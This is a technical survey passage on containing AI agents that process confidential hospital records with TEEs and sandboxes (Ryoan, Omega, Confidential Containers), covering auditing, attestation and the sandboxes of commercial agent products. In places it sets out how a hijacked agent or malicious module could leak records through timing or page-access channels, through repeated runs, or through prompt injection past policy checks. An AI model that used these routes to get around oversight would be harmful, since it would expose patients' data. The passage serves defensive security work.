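Three designs are meant to protect both the host and the hospital's records by including a sandbox in the software that a TEE measures. Ryoan does this for single programs in SGX enclaves, Omega for many agents in one confidential virtual machine (CVM), and Confidential Containers for ordinary Kubernetes pods.

### Ryoan: a sandbox in an enclave

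Haven and SCONE protect a program that its user trusts. *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the user trusts neither the program nor the machine, and that the two may work together. Such a program can leak a record without a network connection by reading a file in pieces whose sizes stand for letters. A malicious kernel that carries out the reads can then decode the sizes. Ryoan is therefore designed to make everything the kernel can observe independent of the secret data.

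Ryoan's sandbox comes from Google's Native Client (NaCl), which confines a compiled program by checking its machine code. This suits an enclave, which has no kernel of its own to separate the sandbox from the program. If the agent operator compiled the hospital's counting program as a Ryoan module, the program would run as follows.

1. The hospital attests the enclave. The measurement identifies Ryoan, and Ryoan checks the signature on the module.
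2. Ryoan disassembles the module and refuses to load it unless every jump leads to a permitted place and every memory access stays within the module's own region. It also rejects modules that contain SGX instructions, and no module can generate new code while it runs.
3. The module prepares itself, for instance by loading statistical tables. It can still use files and the network, because it has not yet seen any records.
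4. Ryoan receives the hospital's whole file before the module starts on it. From then on, the module's system calls no longer reach the kernel. Ryoan answers them itself, using files and memory that it set aside in the enclave.
5. The module produces its answer. Ryoan pads or cuts it to a fixed length, encrypts it and sends it on.
6. Ryoan erases everything the module has changed since step 3.

A module that passes the check in step 2 cannot reach the rest of the process's memory, so it cannot carry out the attack that Schwarz and colleagues built.

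The length of the reply depends only on the length of the input, according to a formula that the user approves. For a readmission rate, the formula could be a constant, such as 100 bytes, so the reply visible to the kernel would be the same size whatever the records contain. The reply is encrypted, and only the hospital or another confined module can read it.

A module's running time may still depend on the records. If it can finish after any of eight fixed intervals, the interval can reveal up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits to the host. Ryoan limits this leak to once per request by giving the module a single pass over its input. It erases the module's state afterwards, forbids modules from passing data in a loop, and sets up new connections whenever one breaks, so the host cannot feed the same records in again.

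Labels extend these rules to work shared by several companies. A label is a set of tags, each naming an owner whose secrets the data may contain. The hospital's file starts with the hospital's tag. The agent operator's first module adds the operator's tag to protect the operator's methods, then sends the data to a statistics company's module. That module can remove only its own company's tag, so it stays confined and can send its result only along the route the hospital approved. A second module from the agent operator removes the operator's tag, and Ryoan removes the hospital's tag when it delivers the answer to the hospital.

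#### What Ryoan costs and leaves open

Hunt and colleagues compared four sandboxed applications with the same programs on ordinary Linux. Image recognition took 27% longer, email filtering 48%, translation 91% and health analysis 419%. The health program spent only about a millisecond on each patient, so the fixed time needed to buffer and pad its data and reset the module added a lot by comparison. Resetting a module is still much faster than restarting it. The virus scanner in the email test took about 25 seconds to load its database but under 10 milliseconds to reset.

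These figures are partly estimates because Ryoan needs SGX2, which was not on sale in 2016. The researchers added delays to stand in for the missing instructions. If those instructions had been as slow as entering and leaving an enclave, the email test would have taken another 25% longer.

Ryoan does not address channels in the hardware, such as page faults, cache timing and the processor's event counters, and it only limits the channel through running time. This is a larger gap for Ryoan than for Haven, because the code in Ryoan's sandbox may leak data on purpose. A module that chooses which of 1,024 memory pages to touch sends the host 10 bits with each choice. It could leak a whole patient record this way without breaking any of Ryoan's rules.

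#### Why an agent does not fit the rules

Ryoan was designed for services that keep no state between requests. A long-lived agent, however, keeps notes and uses them, along with the output of its last script, to write the next one. Under Ryoan, a module that has read the user's data cannot save anything, send its result back to an earlier step or install a missing library. An interpreter could run as a module and take the agent's script as input, but it could not use the just-in-time compilation that speeds up some languages.

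Relaxing the rules would weaken the protection. Each run of the hospital agent's script could leak 3 bits through its timing, so a hijacked agent that reran the script 100 times on the same file could leak 300 bits, enough for a short name and a diagnosis.

The hospital could still use Ryoan for the last step. The agent would develop its script on invented records, and the hospital would let the finished version run once on the real ones. But if the real file contained a date in an unexpected format, the agent could not read the error and try again.

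### Omega: many agents in one CVM

An operator could instead give every agent its own CVM, which has room for ordinary tools and lasting memory. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, found this too slow and too bulky. A CVM took about 18 seconds to boot, and AMD's platform supports only about 500 of them on one server. When they simulated 10,000 agents on 64 servers with one CVM per agent, 1% of requests waited more than 38 seconds to start.

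Omega, their system, puts many agents into one CVM and uses SEV-SNP's privilege levels to separate them from the software that controls them.

| Level | What runs there |
|---|---|
| VMPL0 | A small monitor that sets the other levels' access to memory and runs a virtual TPM |
| VMPL1 | The agent platform, with the policy engine, the logs, encrypted storage and the link to a confidential GPU |
| VMPL2 | The agents and the language model |

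SEV-SNP has only four privilege levels, so the agents have to share one. The platform keeps the agents apart with page tables, as a kernel does with processes. An agent has no direct access to the disk or the network and must ask the platform to contact a tool or another agent.

#### The policy engine

The policy engine runs outside the agent but inside the CVM, so neither the agent nor the cloud operator should be able to change it. It checks each message to a tool or another agent against rules that name permitted destinations, functions and arguments. If the hospital wanted the agent to report its result to a national register, a rule in Omega's language might look like this.

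```
report_rate :- endpointIs("register") ∧ functionIs("submit_rate")
               ∧ le(len(argVal("rate")), 5) ∧ le(numCalls("submit_rate"), 1)
```

The agent could send only one message to one destination, with a value of at most five characters. Even if the language model obeyed a planted note with instructions to send the whole file elsewhere, the attempt would fail.

Bodea and colleagues tested the engine against five kinds of attack, each starting from a malicious instruction in the agent's input. Between 90% and 100% of attempts at each kind succeeded without a policy, and none succeeded with one. However, for one kind of attack, which included changing the amount of a payment, the policy relied on a user to refuse the action. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a request to the language model.

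The result is little evidence of how well the policies would stop unforeseen attacks, because the researchers wrote each policy with the attack in mind and used simulated tools. The policies also didn't fully restore the agent's accuracy. The best of three models made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts in normal use, 71% with a malicious instruction, and 81% with both the malicious instruction and a policy.

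The platform also logs each action and policy decision. If an agent shared memory with the logging software, a script that took over the agent could rewrite the log. The script could not do so here because the platform runs at a higher privilege level than the agents. Each stored entry includes a counter that shows whether the host has restored an old copy.

#### Omega's speed, and what the prototype lacked

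| Measure | Compared with a container per agent | Compared with a CVM per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time to start an agent | 3.3 times slower | 181 times faster |
| Time per turn of the agent | 36% longer | 5–20% shorter |
| Peak memory | 1.54 GiB more | About a tenth as much |

An agent in Omega starts in about a tenth of a second. The containers in the comparison used an ordinary GPU, so the 36% includes the overhead of GPU protection.

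The times per turn don't include measurement for attestation. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the language model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Omega can store those results, so each later request adds only the input and the answer to the attestation, which takes about 0.2 seconds. Without stored results, attestation for the hospital's first request would take almost 26 seconds.

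The prototype that produced these figures did not have the privilege levels or the trusted boot. Bodea and colleagues estimated how much the levels would slow an agent down. They timed a switch between levels at about 0.01 milliseconds and counted how many switches an agent would need. An agent that took ten turns would make 23 calls to the platform, with two switches each, which would add less than half a millisecond. The estimated slowdown is at most 0.03%.

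The levels may plausibly add little time, but the estimate doesn't show that they would isolate code securely. The researchers measured agents running inside a CVM, where an ordinary Linux system kept them separate. A guest-kernel flaw like Copy Fail could let a script there reach the policy engine and the logs.

The Omega paper uses a proof tool to verify the attestation protocol, assuming that the hardware's reports are correct. It excludes physical attacks, side channels and denial of service. It also assumes that a component keeps behaving as measured once a user has approved it. That assumption is less reliable for an agent that writes new code every few minutes, though Omega's sandbox and policies would still restrict the code.

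### Confidential Containers: a pod becomes a virtual machine

Confidential Containers, an open-source project, lets operators run their existing container images in a TEE and keep their Kubernetes tools. It builds on Kata Containers, which runs each pod in a virtual machine. According to the project's *Design Overview*, the TEE encloses a pod, rather than one container or a whole server, so that containers in the pod can exchange data without leaving the TEE while the software that manages the server stays outside.

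To analyse the hospital's records, the agent operator would submit a pod description that selects a confidential runtime. The description includes *init-data*, a document with the guest's settings and a policy on requests from the host.

1. Kata starts a CVM from a general-purpose image. It puts a hash of the init-data into a launch field that the processor includes in its attestation evidence.
2. Software in the guest hashes the init-data it has received and compares the result with that field. If they differ, the pod does not start.
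3. The guest downloads the container images itself. Ordinary Kata downloads them on the host, which could then read them.
4. If an image is encrypted, the guest sends its attestation evidence to a key server called Trustee. The hospital can run Trustee on its own computers and release the key only to a guest it recognises.
5. A management program in the guest, the Kata agent, starts the containers. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with AI.

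#### What the hospital can check

On Intel TDX, the launch measurement covers the firmware, the guest kernel and the kernel's command line, according to CCZoo's *Intel® TDX Confidential Containers*. In Contrast, a related product from Edgeless Systems, the command line contains a hash of the guest's read-only file system, so the measurement covers the management program too. The container images enter the evidence indirectly, because the policy lists their checksums and the init-data hash covers the policy.

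The hospital must therefore check the init-data hash as well as the launch measurement. By default, pods that run different images for different customers can have the same measurement. Confidential Containers warns that two such pods could produce interchangeable attestation reports. If the hospital checked only the measurement, another customer could present evidence from their own pod and receive the hospital's key.

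#### Commands the guest must refuse

Kubernetes lets an administrator open a shell in any running container with `kubectl exec`. In a confidential pod, that shell would give the administrator access to the decrypted records without an attack on the processor. The management program in the guest therefore has to reject some requests that it would normally carry out. According to Confidential Containers' *Init-Data*, the program's policy restricts its interface with Kata on the host.

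| Request | What the cluster's operator could do with it | Suitable rule for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| `ExecProcessRequest` | Run commands in the container | Refuse |
| `ReadStreamRequest` | Read what the script prints | Refuse |
| `WriteStreamRequest` | Send input to a running program | Refuse |
| `SetPolicyRequest` | Replace the policy | Refuse |
| `CreateContainerRequest` | Start another container next to the script | Allow only images with listed checksums |
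| `CopyFileRequest` | Copy files into a container | Refuse, or allow only named files |

Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure*, a guide for its OpenShift version of Kubernetes, tells administrators not to use the permissive default policy in production and, at a minimum, to block `ExecProcessRequest`. Red Hat's sample policy blocks the first four requests in the table but still allows any container and any file copy. If a hospital adopted it unchanged, the cluster's operator could start an unapproved container in the same guest. The Confidential Containers project's example policy is stricter because it permits only one exact image.

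Blocking these commands also breaks an agent harness that sends scripts into the sandbox with `kubectl exec` and reads the results from the logs. The agent operator would have to move the harness into the pod or let the pod receive scripts over an encrypted connection that ends inside the guest.

The policy doesn't cover everything the host can do. Edgeless Systems acknowledges that in Contrast the host can start a pod's containers in any order or leave some out. If the operator puts a network filter in a separate container, the script might run without it. The script's only route to the network should therefore go through the filter, so that the script has no connection when the filter isn't running.

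#### The sandbox inside the pod

The virtual machine separates the script from the host. Inside the guest, the script's container is an ordinary Linux container that shares a kernel with the rest of the pod, so the operator has to configure its seccomp filter, capabilities and mounts as carefully as on an unprotected machine. According to the project's documentation, running an application this way doesn't guarantee that it is confidential or secure.

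Red Hat's recipe for encrypted storage encrypts the disk inside the guest, so the host cannot read it, but it also runs the application's container with the `privileged` setting. That may be acceptable for a reviewed application, but an unreviewed script in that container could take over the guest, including the storage key and the policy on host requests. The agent operator should give the disk to a separate container and run the script in one without that setting.

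Most agent operators rent virtual machines, and on most hardware a CVM cannot start inside another virtual machine. Confidential Containers works around this with a mode called *peer pods*, in which Kubernetes has the cloud provider start the CVM outside the operator's virtual machine. Operators then don't need to rent a whole physical server, but agents that need a new sandbox for each task would have to wait for a CVM to boot unless some are already running.

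### How the chances of failure combine

Two nested boundaries protect the host better than they protect the records. To harm the host, a script in Omega or Confidential Containers has to escape its inner sandbox and then the virtual machine, but any one of three failures would expose the records.

- The hardware fails to shield the guest's memory.
- The measured software, such as the guest kernel or the policy engine, has a flaw that discloses the records.
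- The script sends the records out through a channel that the policy permits.

The probabilities in the following example are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Each is the chance of one failure occurring during a year in which somebody is attacking the system.

| Failure | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| Inner sandbox | 5% |
| Outer virtual machine | 2% |
| Hardware shielding | 2% |
| Measured software | 5% |
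| Permitted output | 10% |

If the failures are independent, the two results are

`P(host harmed) = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001`

`P(records exposed) = 1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.162`

The host is harmed in one case in 1,000, compared with one in 20 if the sandbox were the only barrier. An ordinary microVM would protect the host just as well if it were as hard to escape as the trusted execution environment. The records are exposed in about one case in six, which is higher than the chance of any single failure.

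A processor that never failed would lower the second result only from 16.2% to 14.5%. If the risk from permitted output fell from 10% to 2%, the result would fall to 8.8%. With these numbers, the hospital would gain more from strictly limiting what the script can send than from a better TEE. The inner sandbox also helps protect the records by limiting what the script can send. If removing it raised the risk from permitted output to 30%, exposure would rise to about 35%.

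Ryoan's enclave doesn't protect the host from the code inside it. The host's second barrier, after Ryoan's sandbox, is therefore whatever limits the kernel places on the enclave's process, such as the seccomp filter in SGXJail.

#### When failures come together

Multiplying 5% by 2% is correct only if a failure of the sandbox makes a failure of the virtual machine no more likely. The general formula is

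`P(both fail) = P(sandbox fails) × P(virtual machine fails, given that the sandbox failed)`

If the second factor is 20% instead of 2%, the chance of harm to the host rises tenfold, to 1%. It could be as high as 2% if every failure of the virtual machine came with a failure of the sandbox. Dependence between failures has less effect on the risk to the records. The chance of exposure would be 10% if its three causes overlapped completely and 17% if they never overlapped. Dependence therefore matters most for the cloud operator, which relies on two barriers.

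Failures of the two layers are likely to be somewhat correlated. An attacker skilled enough to exploit the guest kernel is more likely than average to find a flaw in the virtual machine's devices. Root access in the guest also lets a script send those devices requests it could not send before. The same person often configures both layers, so one misunderstanding can weaken both.

In Omega, both boundaries also depend on the same hardware. SEV-SNP's reverse map table keeps the hypervisor from tampering with the guest's memory and keeps the agents away from the platform's memory. The Fabricked and Mior attacks stopped the processor from setting up that table correctly. A cloud operator who used such an attack could read the records and change the policy engine and the logs. The hospital would then lose its protection from the operator, the limits on the script and the evidence of what the script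 had done.

The arithmetic also assumes that the script and the host act separately. A malicious script that cooperates with a malicious host can send records through page accesses or timing, even when the hardware, the measured software and the policy all work as designed. The threat models in Hunt et al. and Bodea et al. exclude such hardware channels, so the 2% for hardware does not include this case. If a hospital thinks such cooperation is likely, it should run the analysis on its own machines.

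## What has to be audited in each design

Before releasing its records, the hospital may ask a security expert to review the software that protects them. Shielding and containment depend on different software. With a small SGX enclave, shielding depends on the processor and the enclave's code, while containment still depends on the host kernel, which may be a hundred times larger than the enclave.

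### Trusted code in seven designs

The sizes in the table below come from three papers. *Gramine-TDX* (Kuvaiskii, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) counts only the lines that go into a working kernel. Linux has more than 20 million lines of source code, but Ubuntu's kernel uses about two million of them. *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) gives line counts for the parts of a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The totals below add together the guest kernel, the guest's firmware and the processor maker's main program for managing CVMs.

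The figure of about 22,000 lines for a small enclave is a rough estimate. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) describes a system without SGX in which the trusted code for a private database lookup came to 40,000 lines. The estimate excludes the 18,000 lines of that system's security monitor, which would not be needed with SGX.

| Design | Trusted for containment | Trusted for shielding | Size of trusted software | Open source? | Who can patch it? | Can a distant party verify it? |
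|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Host kernel, container runtime, settings | Offers no shielding | Host kernel: 2.05 million lines; Kuvaiskii and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | The host's administrator | No, unless a security chip records the host's boot |
| gVisor | Host kernel, Sentry, settings | Offers no shielding | Host kernel as above, plus the Sentry | Yes | The host's administrator | As for a container |
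| MicroVM | Host kernel with KVM, Firecracker | Offers no shielding | Host kernel as above, plus Firecracker | Yes | The host's administrator | As for a container |
| Small SGX enclave | Host kernel | Processor, Intel's signing enclave, the enclave's code | Enclave: about 22,000 lines, estimated from *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks*, 2024 | Enclave: its author decides; microcode: no | Enclave: its author; processor: Intel, through the cloud operator | Yes |
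| SGX with a library operating system | Host kernel | As above, plus the library operating system, Python and packages | Gramine's library: about 40,000 lines; Kuvaiskii and colleagues, 2024; Python and packages are extra | Gramine and Python: yes; microcode: no | Enclave: the agent operator; processor: Intel, through the cloud operator | Yes, except for the script |
| CVM | Host kernel with KVM, virtual machine monitor | Processor and its firmware, guest firmware, guest kernel, programs with root rights | 2.5 million lines on AMD, 3.1 million on Intel; Misono and colleagues, 2024 | Mostly; microcode and some firmware: no | Guest: the tenant; platform: the processor maker, through the cloud operator | Yes, if the boot process measures the kernel |
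| Sandbox inside a CVM | As for a CVM, with the sandbox as an extra barrier | Usually as for a CVM, plus the sandbox and its rules | A CVM's total, plus the sandbox | Depends on the sandbox; microcode: no | As for a CVM | Yes, if the evidence covers the sandbox and its rules |

All seven designs rely on the host kernel for containment. gVisor and microVMs limit which parts of it the script can reach, but don't make it any smaller. A microVM's guest kernel is not in the containment column because the design assumes that the script may take it over. In a CVM, the guest kernel belongs in the shielding column because it handles the decrypted records.

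Shielding can also add code that containment depends on. Misono and colleagues found three published vulnerabilities that let a guest attack its host, all in AMD's technology. At least some involved how the host handles requests that only protected guests make, not ordinary virtual machines.

### What Python adds to a small enclave

A small enclave needs little software because the host kernel still schedules it, runs the drivers and stores the files. If a hospital needs only a routine that decrypts records and counts returning patients, the enclave can consist of that routine, some cryptographic code and a small amount of code for entering and leaving the enclave, all of which an expert could read.

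An agent's Python script needs much more code in the enclave, starting with a library operating system. Gramine's has about 40,000 lines, nearly twice the estimate for the whole small enclave. The script also needs the Python interpreter, its standard library, the statistics package and that package's dependencies. The expert has to review all of this code because it shares the enclave's memory. Whenever the agent needs another package, the operator has to build a new enclave with a new measurement, and somebody should review the new package.

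The enclave's size advantage shrinks but remains, because Gramine's library is about a fiftieth the size of a Linux guest kernel. *Arca* (2026), which compares the two kinds of TEE, defines an enclave's TCB as its runtime and application, and a CVM's as the guest operating system and application. The application includes the Python packages in both cases, so the packages don't favour either design.

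*Parma* (2023), a design for confidential containers, makes a different argument against library operating systems. It argues that a library operating system must check every answer that comes through its interface with the host, whereas with a full guest operating system only the application's network interface is a security boundary. This understates the guest kernel's exposure, since Kuvaiskii and colleagues counted about 1,100 places where a Linux guest kernel reads data that the host controls.

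In both designs, the TCB for shielding also includes the unreviewed script, so the hospital needs a sandbox even if an expert has audited everything else.

### Auditing Omega

Omega, which runs many agents in one CVM, has a small trusted monitor at its most privileged level. Bodea and colleagues based the monitor on COCONUT-SVSM, an existing service module for AMD's CVMs. An expert who reviewed only the monitor would learn how Omega protects its boot records and separates the privilege levels, but not whether its policy engine stops an agent from sending out the hospital's file.

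The policy engine is part of a platform built on Linux, with an orchestrator written in Python. A compiler translates Omega's rules into the language of Open Policy Agent, an existing policy evaluator, which then checks each message. A mistake in the translation could permit a message that the hospital's rule forbids. The expert therefore has to review the compiler, the orchestrator and Open Policy Agent, and also consider flaws in Python and the guest kernel. Adding a sandbox makes the TCB for shielding larger than that of a plain CVM.

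This larger TCB can still be worthwhile, because the sandbox limits the agent's ability to leak data. Omega's interface for agents has only nine functions, including requests to the language model, calls to tools and access to saved notes. An attacker inside an agent would have far fewer ways to reach the platform than the size of Linux suggests. However, the prototype relied on Linux to separate the agents from the platform, so auditing it would also have to cover the system calls that agents can make.

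*Erebor* (Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues, 2025) removes the guest kernel from the trusted computing base for shielding. The kernel still runs most of the virtual machine, but a security monitor controls the page tables, interrupts and communication with the host. A library operating system based on Gramine answers the sandboxed program's system calls, and the monitor blocks all other exits through which the program could send data out. An auditor could then concentrate on the monitor, the library and Intel's TDX software. In tests with real programs, this protection slowed a confidential virtual machine by 4.5–13.2%.

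Erebor suits the hospital's final count better than the agent's whole job because it handles self-contained requests and excludes GPUs. The agent and its language model would have to run elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues also leave timing and hardware side channels out of their threat model.

### What a line count misses

More code usually means more flaws, and nobody can carefully read two million lines. But a line count doesn't show how much of the code an attacker can reach. Kuvaiskii and colleagues used an analysis tool to count the places where a kernel reads input from an untrusted host, and compared three versions of Linux with their own Gramine-TDX, a small kernel that runs a single program in an Intel CVM.

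| Kernel | Compiled lines | Places that read input from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 22.04, general purpose | 2,048,000 | 15,628 |
| Linux adapted for TDX guests | 2,046,000 | 1,098 |
| Linux adapted for Firecracker guests | 1,067,000 | 911 |
| Gramine-TDX | 57,000 | 177 |

Adapting Linux for TDX removed 93% of the places where the kernel reads host input, but hardly any code. Gramine-TDX has a thirty-sixth as many lines as the adapted kernel but about a sixth as many of these places, so the line count exaggerates its advantage. The tool that counts these places can flag harmless ones and miss dangerous ones, and its counts are relevant only to attacks by the host. To assess containment, an auditor should look at the system calls that the agent's code can make.

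A flaw in just one of these places may be enough for an attacker. In the Heckler attack, the host sent a guest an old type of interrupt, which Linux handled as a system call. This could give the attacker control of the guest. Linux's developers have since fixed the flaw.

The code's privilege matters as well as its size. The TDX module has about 45,000 lines, roughly 2% as many as the guest kernel, but it protects every CVM on the machine, so a flaw in it can expose many tenants. A flaw in the hospital's guest kernel exposes only the hospital's guest.

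Published vulnerabilities also suggest that small, privileged programs need special attention. Misono and colleagues found 58 vulnerabilities in AMD's and Intel's CVM technologies up to June 2024. Firmware accounted for 31 and kernel software for 13, although the firmware is far smaller. They searched for entries that named these technologies, so they would have missed ordinary Linux flaws that also affect CVMs. We therefore can't conclude from these counts that a whole guest kernel is safer than the firmware.

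The line counts themselves are uncertain. Misono and colleagues list 206,000 lines of guest firmware for AMD and 764,000 for Intel, but both compiled files are 4 megabytes. Intel's firmware is a modified version of the same project, so its count may include code that isn't compiled into the file.

#### Memory-safe languages

gVisor's Sentry is written in Go, a memory-safe language that protects it from many memory errors. Intel wrote the TDX module in C, which gives no such protection. In their 2026 review of the module, Swidowski and colleagues recommend rewriting it in a language such as Rust, which they say would have almost eliminated memory-safety errors.

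Rust is designed to stop only one of the five vulnerabilities found, an ordinary read beyond the end of a buffer. Three others involved speculative execution, which can get around a check even if the programmer wrote it correctly. The most serious allowed two operations to run in an unsafe order, which a memory-safe language doesn't check for. Using Rust or Go is a real benefit, but an expert should still review the program's logic.

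### Code that outsiders cannot inspect

*Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* leaves microcode out of its line count because the code isn't public, and treats it as part of the hardware. The paper notes that SGX relies on a significant amount of microcode. An enclave's software can be small partly because SGX moves work into this microcode, which the hospital's expert can't read or count.

Containers run on the same processors and also need the microcode to work correctly, but a TEE depends on it for more because the microcode has to enforce the boundary against a hostile kernel.

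Intel publishes the TDX module's source code, but not that of MCHECK, which checks the machine's configuration before TDX starts. Swidowski and colleagues call MCHECK "undocumented, closed source, and complex", and could not review it even though they were working with Intel. Misono and colleagues give no sizes for the Quoting Enclave or the program that loads the TDX module, because they found no public information on them.

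For any closed component, the hospital can check the maker's signature and version number, read published vulnerability notices and ask whether anyone independent has reviewed the source, but it cannot review the source itself.

### Joint reviews of Intel TDX

TDX has had at least three joint reviews by Intel and a large cloud company.

| Review | What the reviewers examined | Vulnerabilities found |
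|---|---|---|
| Google and Intel, published April 2023 | Pre-release source code of version 1.0 | 10 |
| Microsoft and Intel | Version 1.5 | At least 6 |
| Google and Intel, published February 2026 | Version 1.5, mainly live migration and partitioning | 5 |

Project Zero (2023), a Google security team, announced the first review of TDX before the technology reached most customers. The full report, *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), considers attacks from malicious hardware, firmware, hypervisors and guests. The review took nine months and covered 81 possible routes of attack, according to SoS-VO's *Google Audit Finds Vulnerabilities in Intel TDX*. It found ten vulnerabilities. Intel fixed nine by changing the code and addressed the other by changing its guidance to developers.

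Microsoft and Intel jointly reviewed version 1.5. Google's second review, in mid-2025, covered the same version and still found five new vulnerabilities. The most serious let a malicious hypervisor switch a guest into debug mode during migration and read all its memory. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* says the review also identified 35 weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements.

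Swidowski and colleagues read the code, ran experiments on a TDX machine and tried several automated tools, but much of the audit still depended on manual work. The memory errors that one widely used analyser reported were all false positives. Google's language model Gemini was good at finding code vulnerable to speculative execution, but experts had to check its reports, and the TDX module's source code was too long for it to read at once.

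The reviews covered different code and used different methods, and version 1.5 added almost 35,000 lines, so the falling number of vulnerabilities doesn't show that TDX is becoming safer. About 8,000 of the new lines define settings and tables, but the rest includes complicated new operations. The hospital should give these reviews weight because specialists had the source code and Intel's help, and Intel fixed the vulnerabilities, but it should not assume that a reviewed version is free of flaws.

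The 2026 review excluded MCHECK, the Quoting Enclave, guest software, and the separate program that manages a migration, all of which are in the hospital's TCB. It also excluded attacks that track a guest's memory accesses. The hospital needs other evidence for all of these.

The TDX module contains code for migration and other features even if a cloud operator doesn't use them, and an attacker may still be able to exploit that code. Swidowski and colleagues propose letting operators switch off unused features for the whole machine and prove through attestation that they are off. The hospital's expert could then concentrate on auditing the features that remain.

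### What formal proofs cover

A formal proof can rule out whole classes of error, but only under its assumptions and for the parts of the system it models. Misono and colleagues cite two formal studies of TDX. One verifies the attestation mechanism, and the other uses model checking to verify that TDX keeps guest memory confidential and intact. Model checking explores the possible states of a model, so it can miss an error in the real code if the model leaves out the relevant detail.

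Bodea and colleagues analysed Omega's attestation protocol against a simulated attacker who can read, change and drop network messages. They proved that if a user accepts Omega's final evidence, a genuine Omega system calculated the result from the user's request, and the attacker learned neither the request nor the result. The proof assumes secure connections to the store that holds Omega's agents and models. It does not cover the Linux kernel, the Python orchestrator or the agent's judgement.

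Researchers have verified privileged parts of other CVM designs, in addition to the enclave file interface described earlier. *Sharing is caring* (2026) cites verification work on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, and *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Containers* (2025) cites VeriSMo, a verified security module for CVMs. Such proofs are most practical for small components with clearly defined jobs. Kuvaiskii and colleagues consider it impossible to audit or formally verify all of Linux.

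According to Swidowski and colleagues, the TDX module is harder to verify because of how C handles memory and because the module interacts directly with hardware. If the module were written in Rust, reviewers could spend less time on memory errors and more on whether it follows its own rules, though using Rust would not by itself prove the module correct.

### A matching hash is not an audit

Attestation only identifies the software, so an audit is still needed to assess it. The hash in an attestation quote would match even if the code had a serious flaw.

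The flaws that Google found in 2025 were in the latest production version of the TDX module. A hospital that checked a server that summer could have received a genuine quote for Intel's newest software, even though that software still contained the migration flaw. Attestation could not have revealed a flaw that nobody had found.

Attestation may take time to reflect a fix. Intel distributed corrected modules between September and December 2025, disclosed the flaws on 10 February 2026 and planned to start TCB recovery after that. Swidowski and colleagues explain that cloud providers need several months to test and install such updates. In the meantime, a hospital that relied on Intel's list of outdated versions might have accepted an unpatched server.

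If a cloud operator updates the microcode while a guest is running but doesn't restart the Quoting Enclave, new quotes still show the old state. The guest also receives no notice to request a new quote after an update or after migration to another machine. The hospital therefore has to repeat the check on a schedule.

Attestation can still help with a known flaw. The migration flaw affected only guests whose settings allowed migration, and the attestation quote includes that setting. Google says it had never enabled live migration for its customers' TDX machines, and a customer could confirm this from the quote. Until the fix arrived, the hospital could have rejected any guest that allowed migration.

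An expert can audit gVisor's source code and approve it, but without attestation the hospital cannot tell which version the cloud operator runs or whether the operator has changed it. If the hospital or the agent operator runs the host, they can inspect the installed software themselves. They need remote attestation mainly when someone else controls the machine.

### From reviewed source to a published measurement

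An expert reads source code, but the processor measures the finished program. The hospital needs evidence that the program came from the source that the expert approved. Reproducible builds provide this evidence. In a reproducible build, anyone who starts with the same source, tools and settings gets exactly the same file, down to the last bit. The expected measurement is then

`measurement = H(build(source, tools, settings))`

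where *H* stands for the platform's procedure for measuring the loaded program.

Ordinary builds often fail this test even when the source hasn't changed. A compiler may record the time or the name of a folder, or an installer may fetch a newer version of a package. The developer has to remove such differences and use a fixed version of every tool and package. The hospital could then use the following procedure.

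1. The agent operator publishes the source code, the build instructions and the expected measurement.
2. The hospital's expert reviews that exact version, including its packages and security settings.
3. The expert and at least one other party build the program on separate computers and calculate the measurement.
4. If their results match the published one, the hospital adds that measurement to the list its key server accepts.
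5. The hospital compares each attestation quote with the list before it releases the key.

If the operator secretly changed the program before publishing its measurement, the independent builds would not match that measurement. The quote would also fail to match it if the cloud operator later loaded a different program. Neither check would catch an error in the source that the expert overlooked. A compromised compiler could also insert the same malicious code into every build, so the independent builders should obtain and check their tools separately.

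Checking a CVM often requires several expected measurements, because the launch measurement may cover only the guest's firmware. According to Misono and colleagues, the kernel, its start-up options and other boot data may be recorded separately while the guest starts, or may be missing from the evidence. If the hospital compares only the firmware's hash, a host could load a different kernel undetected.

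In Omega, the trusted monitor contains the expected hashes of the guest firmware and kernel, and the boot continues only if both match. The monitor's measurement covers these hashes because they are part of the monitor. The expert still has to rebuild the firmware and kernel to confirm that the hashes belong to the reviewed source.

This procedure does not work for closed components. The hospital's expert cannot rebuild Intel's microcode or MCHECK, so the expert has to rely on the published version number and Intel's signature instead of reviewed source code.

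## What agent platforms use, and the channels no boundary closes

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes a different boundary for each of the company's three main agent products. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* covers the coding agent Codex, and Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* describes an open-source project for running agents on a Kubernetes cluster.

| Product | Where the code runs | Boundary | Main threat |
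|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai (chat) | Anthropic's servers | gVisor container | Code that attacks Anthropic's systems or another customer |
| Claude Code (coding) | The developer's computer | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux | Harmful actions that a tired user approves unread |
| Claude Cowork (office work) | The user's computer | Full virtual machine | A misbehaving model whose user cannot judge its commands |
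| Codex, cloud version | OpenAI's servers | Container | Access to the host or to unrelated data |
| Codex, local version | The developer's computer | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux | Unapproved network access and writing outside the project folder |
| Agent Sandbox | A Kubernetes cluster | gVisor or Kata Containers | Untrusted model-written code and several tenants on one cluster |

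MicroVMs are also in use. Besides the Firecracker customers Prasakis lists, the web version of Claude Code appears to run in a Firecracker guest, according to notes the agent wrote during a test by software developer Willison (2026).

Claude Code originally asked for permission before each write, shell command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. Anthropic then added a sandbox, which lets the agent read files and write in the project folder without asking but blocks the network by default, and requests fell by 84%. Cowork's users are less likely to understand shell commands, so Anthropic gave them a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgement.

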